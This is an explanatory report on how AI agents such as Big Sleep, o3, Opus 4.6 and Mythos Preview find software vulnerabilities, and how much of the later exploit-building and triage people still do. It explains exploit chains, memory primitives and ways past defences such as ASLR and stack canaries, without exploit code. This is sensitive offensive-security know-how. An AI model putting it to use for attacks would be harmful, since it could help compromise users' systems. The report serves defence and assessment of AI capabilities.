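# When AI Models Find Vulnerabilities and People Build the Exploit Chains

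## What it takes to turn a bug into a working attack

A vulnerability, or bug, is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make a program do something it should not. An exploit is a program that uses one or more bugs to gain a capability the attacker should not have, such as reading someone else's files or running commands on their machine. Building exploits takes different skills from finding bugs, and it has remained difficult for human researchers despite decades of work, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues note in *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build exploits.

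Since about 2024, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have become useful for finding software flaws. Security researchers have described cases in which a model found a flaw and a person then did some or all of the work to turn it into an attack. In other cases, mostly from 2026, the model did nearly everything. These accounts are hard to compare without knowing what that work involves.

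### From flaw to chain

A hypothetical web browser has had a flaw in its picture decoder for years. Each picture file states its own width, and the decoder uses that number without checking it. A file that gives a false width makes the decoder write a few bytes past the end of the memory it reserved.

Discovery means finding a vulnerability that nobody knew about. A reviewer or a language model might notice the missing check while reading the code, or a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for problems, might trigger the bug. At this stage, the finder suspects a few lines of code but doesn't yet know whether a picture from the web can reach them with a false width, since an earlier check may reject the file. The bug is a zero-day while no fix exists. Once the maintainers have disclosed or patched it, it becomes an N-day, which attackers can still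 use against anyone running the old version.

The next step is triage, which means deciding whether the reported bug is real, what causes it and how serious it is. The symptom can appear far from the cause, since the stray bytes might do nothing until an unrelated part of the browser reads them a second later and fails. Triage produces an explanation of the bug and a first estimate of its severity, based on reasoning about what an attacker could do, which nobody has tried yet.

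A proof of concept is an input or program that shows the bug exists, often only by crashing the software. Here it is a doctored picture that crashes the page. Sometimes the proof of concept comes before an explanation of the bug, as when a fuzzer finds an input that causes a crash. The flaw that a Google agent found in the database engine SQLite in 2024 was also demonstrated by a crash. Such a crash shows only that outside input can reach the bug. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept does not show that an attacker could use the bug to cause harm.

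An attacker usually wants more than a crash. The stray bytes overwrite whatever is next to the picture in memory, so the attacker has to control what they change and keep the browser running afterwards. If that works, the bug gives the attacker a primitive, which is a limited, reusable capability such as reading or changing a piece of memory. The attacker still has to work out which memory to change, where it is, and how to get from changed data to running code.

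An attacker who can answer those questions has an exploit that runs their code inside the browser. But the code runs in the process that handles web pages, which is confined to a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised program can reach. To get to the user's files, the attacker needs another bug, in the sandbox or in the operating system under it. An exploit chain combines several bugs or primitives in this way, each getting past a barrier the previous one could not.

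Even a complete chain may work only one time in five on the machine where its author built it. Weaponization is the further work of making an exploit work reliably against a real, defended target. Reliability matters because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, an attacker may get only one attempt.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets through roughly this sequence. It gives the model a known bug in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and checks for 16 capabilities in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, gaining primitives inside the engine, extending them to the rest of the process's memory, and taking control of what the process executes. Each submission runs three times with memory arranged differently, and a capability counts only if it appears every time. Lee and Brumley accept that this undercounts unreliable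 exploits. The results also give some idea of where the effort goes, counted in turns of one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. When Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, reached the top tier, it had its first engine primitives within about 40 turns but needed between 110 and 200 to finish.

### Why a crash proves so little

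The *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* for Chromium, the code base behind Chrome, warn that "most crashes do not indicate vulnerabilities", because the browser deliberately stops itself when, for instance, memory runs out. The guidelines also exclude many genuine memory errors in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back, because a protection named MiraclePtr covers them. If a crash report shows that the protection was active, Chromium's developers treat the bug as an ordinary fault and send it to the engineers responsible for the affected feature.

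A real memory error can also be too weak to build an exploit from. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in the video library FFmpeg. The flaw, which is similar to the imaginary picture bug, lets an attacker write a few bytes past the end of a reserved area of memory. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, thought it would be challenging to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a bug that let a guest virtual machine write into its host's memory. That would make it easy to crash the host, but the model failed to produce a working exploit from the bug. A crash can itself be the harm. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD would let a stranger repeatedly crash machines over the network without gaining control of them.

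A bug can also be more serious than it first appears. Carlini and colleagues discuss a Linux bug from 2024 that a fuzzer had reported as an improper read, because the detection tool reports only the first bad access. The same faulty calculation also wrote to memory, which is far more useful to an attacker, and Mythos Preview built an exploit on it. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, a V8 bug whose triggering input crashed only the version of the engine that developers use for debugging. On the version that ships to users, the same input produced a harmless error message. GPT-5.4 found the cause of the crash, then found a variant that corrupted memory in the shipped version. It managed to run its own code, though the target had several of the usual defences switched off.

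A severity estimate based on a crash can be too high or too low, and often the only way to find out is to try to build the exploit.

### What stands in the way

A mitigation is a defence that leaves the bug in place but makes it harder to exploit. Modern systems use several at once, which is why attackers need exploit chains.

The most widespread defence is address randomisation. Ubuntu's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)* describes it as shuffling the location of key memory areas so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Most current Linux distributions switch it on by default, and the version that protects the kernel, the core of the operating system, is called KASLR. Carlini and colleagues use it to explain chaining: an attacker who can write anywhere in memory still does not know what is being overwritten, but a second bug that leaks memory contents can supply the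 missing address. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* adds that randomisation makes every information leak more valuable. A bug that only reveals an address would be nearly useless alone, but it becomes the first link in a chain of bugs.

Control-flow protection guards the points that determine what a program runs next. When a function finishes, the program returns to an address stored in memory, and overwriting that address is the classic way to take over. One defence places a secret value, called a stack canary, in front of the address and checks it before the function returns, so an overflow that changes the canary is detected. Others keep a protected second copy of the return addresses, make tables of code addresses read-only, or prevent the processor from executing memory that holds data. Attackers get around the last of these by chaining together fragments of the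 program's own code, but they need to know where the fragments are, so they still have to defeat randomisation.

The kernel's developers distinguish deterministic defences from statistical ones. Nobody can write to read-only memory, whereas a canary or a random address protects only while it stays secret. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless class KASLR, which randomises the kernel's addresses, as a hard barrier rather than a defence that only makes an attack tedious. The two descriptions are broadly compatible, because an attacker has to guess the addresses until a leak reveals them and removes the barrier.

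Memory tagging catches the improper access itself. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes how the system gives each piece of memory it allocates a secret tag. The hardware allows access only to requests that carry the matching tag, and the program crashes if the tags don't match. The picture bug would fail here if its stray bytes fell on memory with a different tag. Apple keeps such a system permanently on in its M5 chip, and the security firm Calif attacked that defence in 2026.

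Developers use sandboxes to limit damage because they expect some attacks to succeed. Chromium's severity ratings closely follow this reasoning. Memory corruption in the page-handling process normally rates as high severity, as does a sandbox escape that works only after an attacker has taken over that process. A chain that runs code outside the sandbox is critical, although each bug in it would rate lower alone. V8 has a further sandbox inside the page-handling process, which isolates the memory holding a page's JavaScript objects. Cheng and colleagues compare even the top tier of ExploitBench, which requires escaping this inner sandbox, to taking over one browser tab.

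The number of bugs an attack needs therefore depends at least as much on the target as on the bug. In early 2026 Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, which gave full control to anyone who could reach the machine. According to Carlini and colleagues, one memory-corruption bug was enough because FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel, and its compiler setting added canaries only to functions with a certain kind of array, which the vulnerable function did not have. They admit that reading the source might have led them to expect a canary to block the attack. In the Linux kernel, the same model found a number of improper writes, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of those over the network. It did succeed from an ordinary user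 account on the machine, with nearly a dozen chains of two, three and sometimes four vulnerabilities.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of defences. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 of 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120. The researchers then turned the defences on and reran each model on only the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. GPT-5.4's attack from the debug-only crash was among those that failed.

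### What an agent does

The models in these accounts nearly always work as agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, reading results and choosing their next action. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers on the subject, criticizes inconsistent use of the word "agent", but the different uses share this loop. The loop suits exploit work because most attempts fail, and how one fails guides the next.

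Agents mostly use the same tools as a human researcher: a command line, a compiler, a fuzzer, and a debugger, which can stop a program midway to inspect its memory. When the source code isn't published, they also need a decompiler, which turns the finished program back into roughly readable code. ExploitBench gives its agents six tools. One delivers the task, one runs commands, three handle files, and the last submits an attempt to a verifier, which automatically checks whether the agent's output does what was asked. Carlini and colleagues put the agent in a container with no internet access, along with the program and its source code, and ask it in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, forms a guess, runs the program to test it, and tries again.

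Some steps require a person to do physical work. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) let agents ask for human help while checking suspected flaws in the built-in software of small devices. One agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer and suggested brands and models.

In an unaided run, people set the agent's goal and environment but supply no technical steps. In an expert and model team, a skilled person makes or corrects technical choices while the agent works. A single project can include both. For several browsers, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found the primitives and combined them "fully autonomously", and that staff then "worked with" the model to make the result more severe.

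### Who did what

Labels such as "autonomous" can describe part of a project or all of it, so it helps to ask about each step separately. The right-hand column below gives the answers for a Linux kernel bug that Bajaj and colleagues found, exploited and patched with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model.

| Step | What to ask | The Linux kernel case |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the target | Who picked the program, and the part of it to examine? | People picked the kernel; the agent picked out related functions |
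| Found the bug | Who or what first hit the flaw? | A fuzzer, steered by the agent |
| Confirmed it | Who explained the cause and showed that the bug was real? | The agent, in several hours and after many failures |
| Built the primitive | Who turned the fault into a usable capability? | An expert found the way through after the agent had failed for two days |
| Got past the mitigations | Who dealt with each defence, and were the defences on? | The agent, with an expert correcting its choice of technique; defences on |
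| Made the result reliable | Who made it work repeatedly, and on what system? | Not stated; the exploit won a $10,000 bounty from Google |

The attack nearly failed at the fourth row. A safety check in the kernel stopped the process as soon as the bug was triggered, before the agent could exploit it, and the expert contributed a way to delay that stop. The agent did most of the rest, though it worked from a collection of techniques that people had compiled, some of them unpublished. Bajaj and colleagues also observe that the agent recognized an unsuitable technique only after trying it and getting an error, whereas a trained person could have ruled it out beforehand.

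Published accounts differ on whether these rows still need a person. In October 2026, Bajaj and colleagues concluded that human expertise remains necessary at critical steps for complex vulnerabilities on a hardened Linux kernel. Their paper is mainly about discovery, and the conclusion rests on one exploit and on a model they distinguish from security-specialised ones such as Mythos. Six months earlier, Carlini and colleagues had claimed that Mythos Preview could find and chain Linux kernel bugs independently. They were assessing their own company's model, and outsiders could check very little of the claim at the time because over 99% of the bugs it had found were still unpatched.

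## Model-found bugs in SQLite and the Linux kernel, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 and 2025, security researchers were already using models much weaker than Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview to find real bugs. Google researchers found two in SQLite, and Sean Heelan found one in the Linux kernel. In each case, people had set up much of the search before the model started.

### Naptime, June 2024

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting memory errors in small programs. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that current models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. The model was given a whole source file and had to answer with a single input that would break the program, without writing out its reasoning or trying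 anything first.

Glazunov and Brand's own system, Naptime, turned the model into an agent with a code browser, a debugger and a place to run small scripts. The name comes from the hope that the researchers could nap while it worked. When the model reported success, a verifier checked whether the target had crashed. The model was very inefficient at weighing several ideas within one attempt, which the researchers had hoped it could do. They instead ran many independent attempts of up to 16 steps each and used the verifier to identify the successes.

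In one group of tests, a model had to overflow a piece of memory so that the program printed a score it could not normally reach. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored 0.05 in Meta's paper, 0.71 with a single Naptime attempt per problem and 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts alone do not explain the gain, since the model reached only 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt. On a harder group of memory-corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with 20 Naptime attempts. But some of those test programs contained an unintended easy crash, and the score fell to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed it.

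The researchers thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they could matter to a security researcher's daily work. A test program always contains a bug, and the model's input always reaches it. In real software, much of the work is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker can control there. For their next experiment, the researchers themselves narrowed down where to look.

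### Big Sleep and the first SQLite bug, October 2024

Naptime became Big Sleep when the AI laboratory Google DeepMind joined the project. In early October 2024 the team reported a memory error in SQLite to its developers. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. The team got the idea of testing SQLite from a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, where another team's system had found a less serious SQLite crash earlier that year.

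The method was variant analysis, which starts from a fixed bug and looks for similar ones that the fix missed. Human attackers do this too, and Project Zero kept seeing real attacks that used variants of patched bugs. The team thought this method suited the models of the time better than open-ended searching because it removes much of the ambiguity. A recent change points the model to particular code and suggests what might be wrong with it.

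People collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed those that were trivial or only touched documentation. They then gave the agent the developers' description of a change and the exact lines altered, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain.

The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent formed a vague hypothesis that SQLite might mishandle the conditions in such queries. It modified the developers' test for the change and ran it, but the test failed to start because Google's copy of SQLite lacked a required add-on. The agent identified what was missing from the error message, searched for a built-in feature to replace it, and wrote a new query using that feature. The new query crashed the program, though the fault was in a different function from the one the agent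 had been studying.

SQLite identifies a table's columns by number and uses −1 as a special value for the row's own identifier. The function that crashed treated the special value as an ordinary column number, so it wrote outside the memory it had set aside. After the crash, the agent clearly explained how the special value caused the fault, wrote a one-line query to trigger it, and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send. The agent seemed to know SQLite better than Google's researchers, who admit that even with an explanation of the flaw, they would have had to read more of the code to see how to trigger it.

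The agent therefore found the bug and did much of the triage, but its report ended at a failed assertion, a self-check that developers switch on in test versions. The researchers worked out that in a version without the check, the bad write would corrupt an address that the program uses a moment later, and they called the result "likely exploitable". They based this on their own testing and did not publish an exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before it had reached an official release, so ordinary users were not exposed.

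Fuzzers had missed this bug, even though a short query triggers it, partly because of how they were set up. Google's public fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, tested a version of SQLite without the relevant feature, and another test setup contained an older copy of the function that did not have the bug. A suitable setup existed, but few people seemed to use it. The team then ran the fuzzer AFL on the right program, after checking that its starting examples contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours, and adding the keywords to its dictionary did not help much. It seemed to need a starting example very close to the crashing query, because AFL measures progress by the amount of code an input runs, which was a poor guide to this bug.

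But 150 CPU-hours is only about six days on a single processor core, and the team conceded that AFL is badly suited to database queries, because altering a query at random usually produces nonsense. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective, and called its own results highly experimental. It also described one successful run without giving a success rate, which makes the cost of the discovery hard to judge.

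### Heelan's test of o3, May 2025

In spring 2025 Heelan was looking for bugs in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using a protocol called SMB. He had taken this up as a break from building tools around language models. When OpenAI released its model o3, he used the bugs he had already found to test it. He describes the results in Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)

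Heelan's main test was a bug in how ksmbd handles logins through Kerberos, an authentication system. The server deletes its record of the current user, assuming that later code will either replace the record or not use it. Heelan had found that an attacker could prevent the replacement and still make the server use the old record. The server then uses memory it has already freed, which is called a use-after-free. Finding the bug requires working out how to reach the deletion, how to avoid the replacement, and which other code still uses the record. Heelan considered it moderately difficult and estimated that he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

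He gave o3 no tools, so unlike Big Sleep it was not an agent and had to find the bug by reading the code. He wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated bug-finding system, so he selected the code using a method that a program could follow. He took the code for one type of request, the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a depth of three, and added the code that receives requests and passes them on. The total was about 3,300 lines. The depth was exactly what the Kerberos bug required, so his knowledge of the bug helped determine which code o3 received.

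Heelan also told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs, explained how ksmbd works and where attacks might come from, and urged it to report nothing rather than report a false positive. He likened this wording to saying a prayer, because he had not tested whether it helped.

Heelan ran the prompt 100 times with o3, which found the Kerberos bug in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. He counts another 28 reports as false alarms. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan describes o3's result as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but with counts this small, the difference between 8 and 3 could easily be due to chance.

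A success rate of 8% can still be useful if runs are cheap. Assuming each run has the same independent chance, 20 runs would find the bug at least once about four times in five. But somebody then has to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. In a reply to a reader, Heelan compares the approach to fuzzing, where a high proportion of useless output does no harm if an automatic check can remove it, but he had no such check here.

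Heelan next gave o3 the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines. If this worked, an automated system could hand over whole files. o3 did much worse, finding the Kerberos bug in only 1 of 100 runs. At that rate, 100 runs would miss it more than a third of the time. In the output of the other runs, Heelan found a report of a similar bug he had not known about, in the code that handles a user logging off. Willison (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, a commentary with the same title as Heelan's post, takes this to mean that one run in 100 found the new bug. Heelan puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

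The logoff bug, CVE-2025-37899, depends on the server handling two requests at nearly the same time. A file server works on many requests at once, each in its own worker. From version 3.0, SMB lets a client attach two network connections to the same login session, and both rely on a single record of who the user is. Suppose one worker is writing a file for a request on connection A when a logoff request arrives on connection B. The worker handling the logoff waits for other requests on connection B to finish, but not for those on connection A, so it deletes the user record while the file-writing worker is still using it. The file-writing worker then reads memory that the kernel may already have reused.

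According to o3's report, an attacker might be able to corrupt the kernel's memory and run code there, or might only crash the server, depending on the timing. The kernel developers accepted that the flaw was real. Their description, published in NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), gives a slightly different example, in which the other connection is still joining the session when the record is freed.

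Heelan also learned from the report that his own proposed fix for the Kerberos bug was insufficient. He had suggested clearing the server's reference to the user record immediately after deleting the record. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record in the short gap between the two steps. Heelan had exploited the same property of shared sessions to reach an earlier ksmbd bug, but had not thought of it this time. When he reread o3's reports on the Kerberos bug, he found that some contained the same mistake and others did not. He doubts he would have noticed the better reports among so many false ones without already knowing what to look for.

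A reader objected in the comments that the new bug was closely related to the one Heelan was using as a test, and that Heelan had really made the discovery himself while checking the model's output. The objection has some merit, since Heelan chose the server and the kind of bug, and the model had no way of checking which of its reports was right. But o3 did explain a flaw that Heelan, an expert, had missed in code he was already auditing. Heelan thought o3 could make expert researchers much more efficient but was not about to replace them.

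The Kerberos result may have quickly become outdated. In an August 2025 social-media post reproduced by Intruder, a developer claimed that GPT-5 could reliably find the same bug with help from code-analysis tools. The post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Glazunov and Brand's earlier findings on the value of tools.

### The second SQLite bug, July 2025

On 15 July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite bug, CVE-2025-6965. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, claimed in *A summer of security* (2025) that the flaw was "known only to threat actors" and that Google had predicted it was about to be used. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

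In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson said that the company's threat intelligence analysts, who track hacking groups, had found traces suggesting that attackers were preparing a zero-day, but could not immediately tell which bug it was. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. If this is right, human attackers found the bug before the agent did, and the analysts' clues narrowed its search of SQLite.

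Google's credit for the discovery is also more cautious than Walker's announcement. The catalogue entry that the company filed, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Neither the entry nor the announcement explains how they divided the work. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give technical details, which left it unclear what information Big Sleep had received and how Google knew that an attack was close. SecurityWeek could find no reports of anyone exploiting an SQLite flaw in the wild. That does not refute Google, since a prevented attack would leave no such report, but outsiders have only Google's word that it prevented one.

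SQLite numbers the columns that a certain type of query refers to, but one part of the program stores that number in a space too small for values above 32,767. Larger numbers become negative, and SQLite then uses them to look up a position that does not exist. Google's later advisory, which Coopersmith forwarded to a security mailing list (*SQLite*, 2025), describes an improper read and an improper write, and warns that an attacker could run code remotely.

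SQLite's developers describe only an improper read, and point out that the attacker must first be able to run arbitrary database commands, which few applications allow. The developers think most catalogue entries about their software exaggerate the danger, partly because bug hunters gain money or prestige from severe findings. Google's advisory is more specific about the write, citing the lines of code responsible, but the developers' point about access applies to both a read and a write. Walker called the flaw critical, whereas Google's catalogue entry from the same day rates it "high" and the attack as complex. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* also rates it below critical because of the conditions an attacker would need. Such disagreement about severity is to be expected when nobody has shown the companies an exploit.

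### Whether anyone built an exploit

There appears to be no public, working exploit that uses any of these three bugs to give an attacker control. The cases show models finding bugs with considerable help, but not people weaponizing them.

For the 2024 SQLite bug, Google published a query that crashes a test version. More public code exists for CVE-2025-6965, but it does not clearly do more than cause a crash. EIP's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a page on a site that tracks exploits, lists one working proof of concept, written by somebody outside Google, and classes its effect as denial of service. Vulners, another database, lists a module presented as a Windows exploit for the bug, although the module's summary only describes triggering memory corruption. The attackers Google was tracking may have had a real exploit. If so, they built it without help from Big Sleep's discovery, and Google has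 not published it.

EIP's record for the kernel's logoff bug, *CVE-2025-37899*, counts three public exploits, but its own analysis classes all three as write-ups, and one of them appears to be about a different program. Heelan's write-up contains no exploit code. EIP also marks the bug as exploited in the wild, citing the security company VulnCheck, without describing an attack. That flag deserves checking, but it is not evidence that anyone turned o3's report into an exploit. Heelan stopped at finding the bug and studied exploit building only later, with a different program, the JavaScript engine QuickJS.

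| Step | SQLite, October 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Linux kernel, May 2025 (o3) | SQLite, July 2025 (Big Sleep, model not named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the target | People picked SQLite and filtered the code changes | Heelan picked ksmbd, the code to read and the type of bug | Google staff, following traces of an attack |
| Found the bug | The agent | The model | Attackers, according to Google; then a Google analyst assisted by the agent |
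| Confirmed it | The agent caused and explained a crash; people judged whether it was exploitable | Heelan picked out the report; kernel developers fixed the bug | Google explained the cause but not who worked it out |
| Built the primitive, got past the mitigations, made the result reliable | No public exploit | No public exploit | No public exploit that gives control |

Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025) gives some idea of the missing work by describing how the security firm exploited another bug in the same file server. Its researchers had found several bugs and first experimented with use-after-free bugs, which are reputed to be almost always exploitable. Many of these depended on precise timing, so the researchers chose a more predictable bug instead. They adapted a technique that another researcher had published for a 2021 bug and built an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of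 a machine running Ubuntu 22.04. The exploit failed in less than a tenth of their trials, though a failure could crash the whole system.

The Doyensec researchers also considered attacking over the network, but judged this considerably harder than the local attack they had completed. They had no second bug to leak the kernel's addresses, and they ran short of time. They did not discuss the logoff bug that o3 found, but it is also a use-after-free that depends on timing, and Heelan had presented it as a remote vulnerability. Anyone trying to exploit it remotely would probably have to solve both problems that Doyensec chose to avoid.

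## Checking and ranking what models find

Heelan had to sort o3's correct reports from its false alarms by hand because nothing in his setup could check them. By 2026, agents often tested their own findings before a person saw them, which automated some of the triage. The extent of this automation differed between confirming that a bug is real, explaining its cause, and judging whether an attacker could exploit it.

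### Running the program instead of rereading the code

In October 2026 Bajaj and colleagues, who work at Arizona State University, described a workflow they had used on operating system kernels, Windows drivers, web applications and the firmware of small devices. It has five phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the agent works out where outside input enters the target, how its components interact and which open-source libraries it contains.
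2. Scoping: the agent or the researchers choose the components and types of bug to concentrate on.
3. Hypothesis creation: the agent proposes specific flaws, sometimes with help from a fuzzer, and may write an input meant to reach each one.
4. Verification: the agent runs that input against the target, or another agent reviews the claim. A claim that fails goes back for more evidence or into the bin.
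5. Downstream use: people or agents explain the surviving bugs, report them, patch them or combine them.

In the fourth phase, running the program is a better form of verification than having a second model read the code. A model that overlooks a length check in a distant function will write a convincing report of a bug that cannot happen, and a second model reading the same lines can easily make the same mistake. When the program runs, the check takes effect whether or not either model noticed it. Most of the flaws that agents proposed in Windows drivers were false, in some cases because the agents had missed this kind of check.

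Drivers are hard to run in isolation, so the researchers used symbolic execution. This method works through a program's instructions with unknown values in place of the input and calculates whether any input could cause the fault. It eliminated many claims. The agents rarely produced an input that triggered a suspected flaw, but when they did, the finding was very likely real. A person still had to sort through the remaining claims.

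An agent analyzing one firmware image reported that the device encrypted its Bluetooth traffic with blank keys. The code did contain blank keys, so rereading it would have supported the report. But when the researchers pressed the agent to validate its claim, captured traffic showed that the device never activated that code and did not encrypt at all. The agent withdrew the finding.

Mozilla had a similar experience with Firefox. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla's early audits, in which models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 read risky code, produced too many false positives to use widely. In its 2026 system, the agent writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug. Memory errors are checked with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory improperly. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security,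 in *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, that his team had seen fewer than 15 false positives in total. Most arose because the agent had changed a precondition, for example by switching on a setting meant for testing.

Running the program proves only that something happens under the conditions of the test, and this matters more when the bug isn't a memory error. Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported over 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, and had run a proof of concept for each on a local copy. Another round of triage by agents halved the list, keeping the ones that a remote attacker could control. The researchers checked the rest by hand and still found many false reports. One described a process that exposed an organisation's cloud credentials, but only a developer who already had access to those credentials could start it. Another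 described one user reaching a second user's data, which the application's designers had intended. AddressSanitizer can detect memory errors without information about the designers' intent, because no program is supposed to write outside its own memory, but whether many web flaws are bugs depends on that intent.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested automatic confirmation on a larger scale. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams searched real open-source programs, most of them with planted bugs, for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43. (DARPA originally gave the number planted as 70.) They also found 18 bugs that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.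 In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted bugs.

*SoK*, an analysis of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), explains that a system proved a bug by submitting an input that made the program fail, usually by crashing it. The organisers provided the entry points, small programs that pass input to the code being tested, so the systems did not have to show that outside input could reach that code. The organisers also penalised mistakes lightly, so a team whose submissions were right only half the time lost 6% of its score.

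The patches partly show whether the systems found the causes of the crashes. Organisers tested each patch against the crashing inputs from every team, so a patch that only blocked one input could fail on another. This is a stronger check than a fluent explanation, but it depends on whether the teams found enough different inputs.

In the final, the systems also had to judge 13 alerts like those from code-scanning tools, 8 of them correct and 5 wrong. A verdict earned at most one point, compared with six for a patch, because the organisers considered validating a report partly subjective. No task required an exploit. DARPA later paid the finalists to try their systems on important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 vulnerabilities by the time this work ended in March 2026.

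### The 112 Firefox reports

In early 2026, Anthropic researchers used Opus 4.6 to look for vulnerabilities in Firefox. Within 20 minutes, it reported a use-after-free in the browser's JavaScript engine. While three researchers checked this bug before filing it, the model produced fifty more crashing inputs, according to Anthropic. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without validating each crash, even if they were unsure whether it mattered for security, which left that judgement to Mozilla's engineers.

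Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* counts 22 security-sensitive bugs, 14 of them high severity, and 90 other bugs, which matches the total of 112 reports Anthropic sent. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) gives matching figures. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 were confirmed as true positives, which is consistent with these counts because a reproducible crash is a genuine bug even when an attacker has no use for it. But a true-positive rate of 100% is very weak evidence of how well a model ranks its findings, since only about one report in five described a security flaw and one in eight a high-severity one.

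The reports were still far better than Mozilla was used to. Each included a minimal test case, which let the engineers reproduce the problem quickly, and the first fixes landed within hours. Anthropic also supplied candidate patches.

Mozilla then built its own system and ran it with Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 security bugs that the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Two-thirds were serious, compared with one-eighth of Opus 4.6's reports. Much of that difference comes from how they were counted, because the 271 include only bugs that Mozilla had already accepted as security flaws.

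### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, most of which have fewer staff than Mozilla. Before sending a report to a project's maintainers, Carlini and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model judge whether the bug was "real and interesting". This step mainly removed real but trivial bugs. Outside contractors then checked the remaining reports. By April 2026 they had reviewed 198, and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%.

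A larger set of reviews had less favourable results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, covers 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Six independent security firms assessed nearly all of them, and Anthropic's staff did the rest. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid but kept only 1,094 in the top two severity levels, downgrading almost a third of the valid findings. The model was therefore better at identifying real bugs than at rating their severity. The 198 earlier reports may have been an easier or more carefully chosen set.

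Skilled reviewers reproduce each reported problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report. Mythos Preview produced candidates much faster than reviewers could check them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376, about one in six. The firms had confirmed 94.2% of those, but fewer than a third of the confirmed bugs had reached maintainers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* attributes part of the delay to the maintainers' workload, which Anthropic considers when deciding whom to contact.

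Many reports skip outside review. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities in 281 projects. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them, roughly seven in ten, without independent review, at the maintainers' request. By November the number sent directly had risen to 3,225, and Anthropic warned that these might include false positives.

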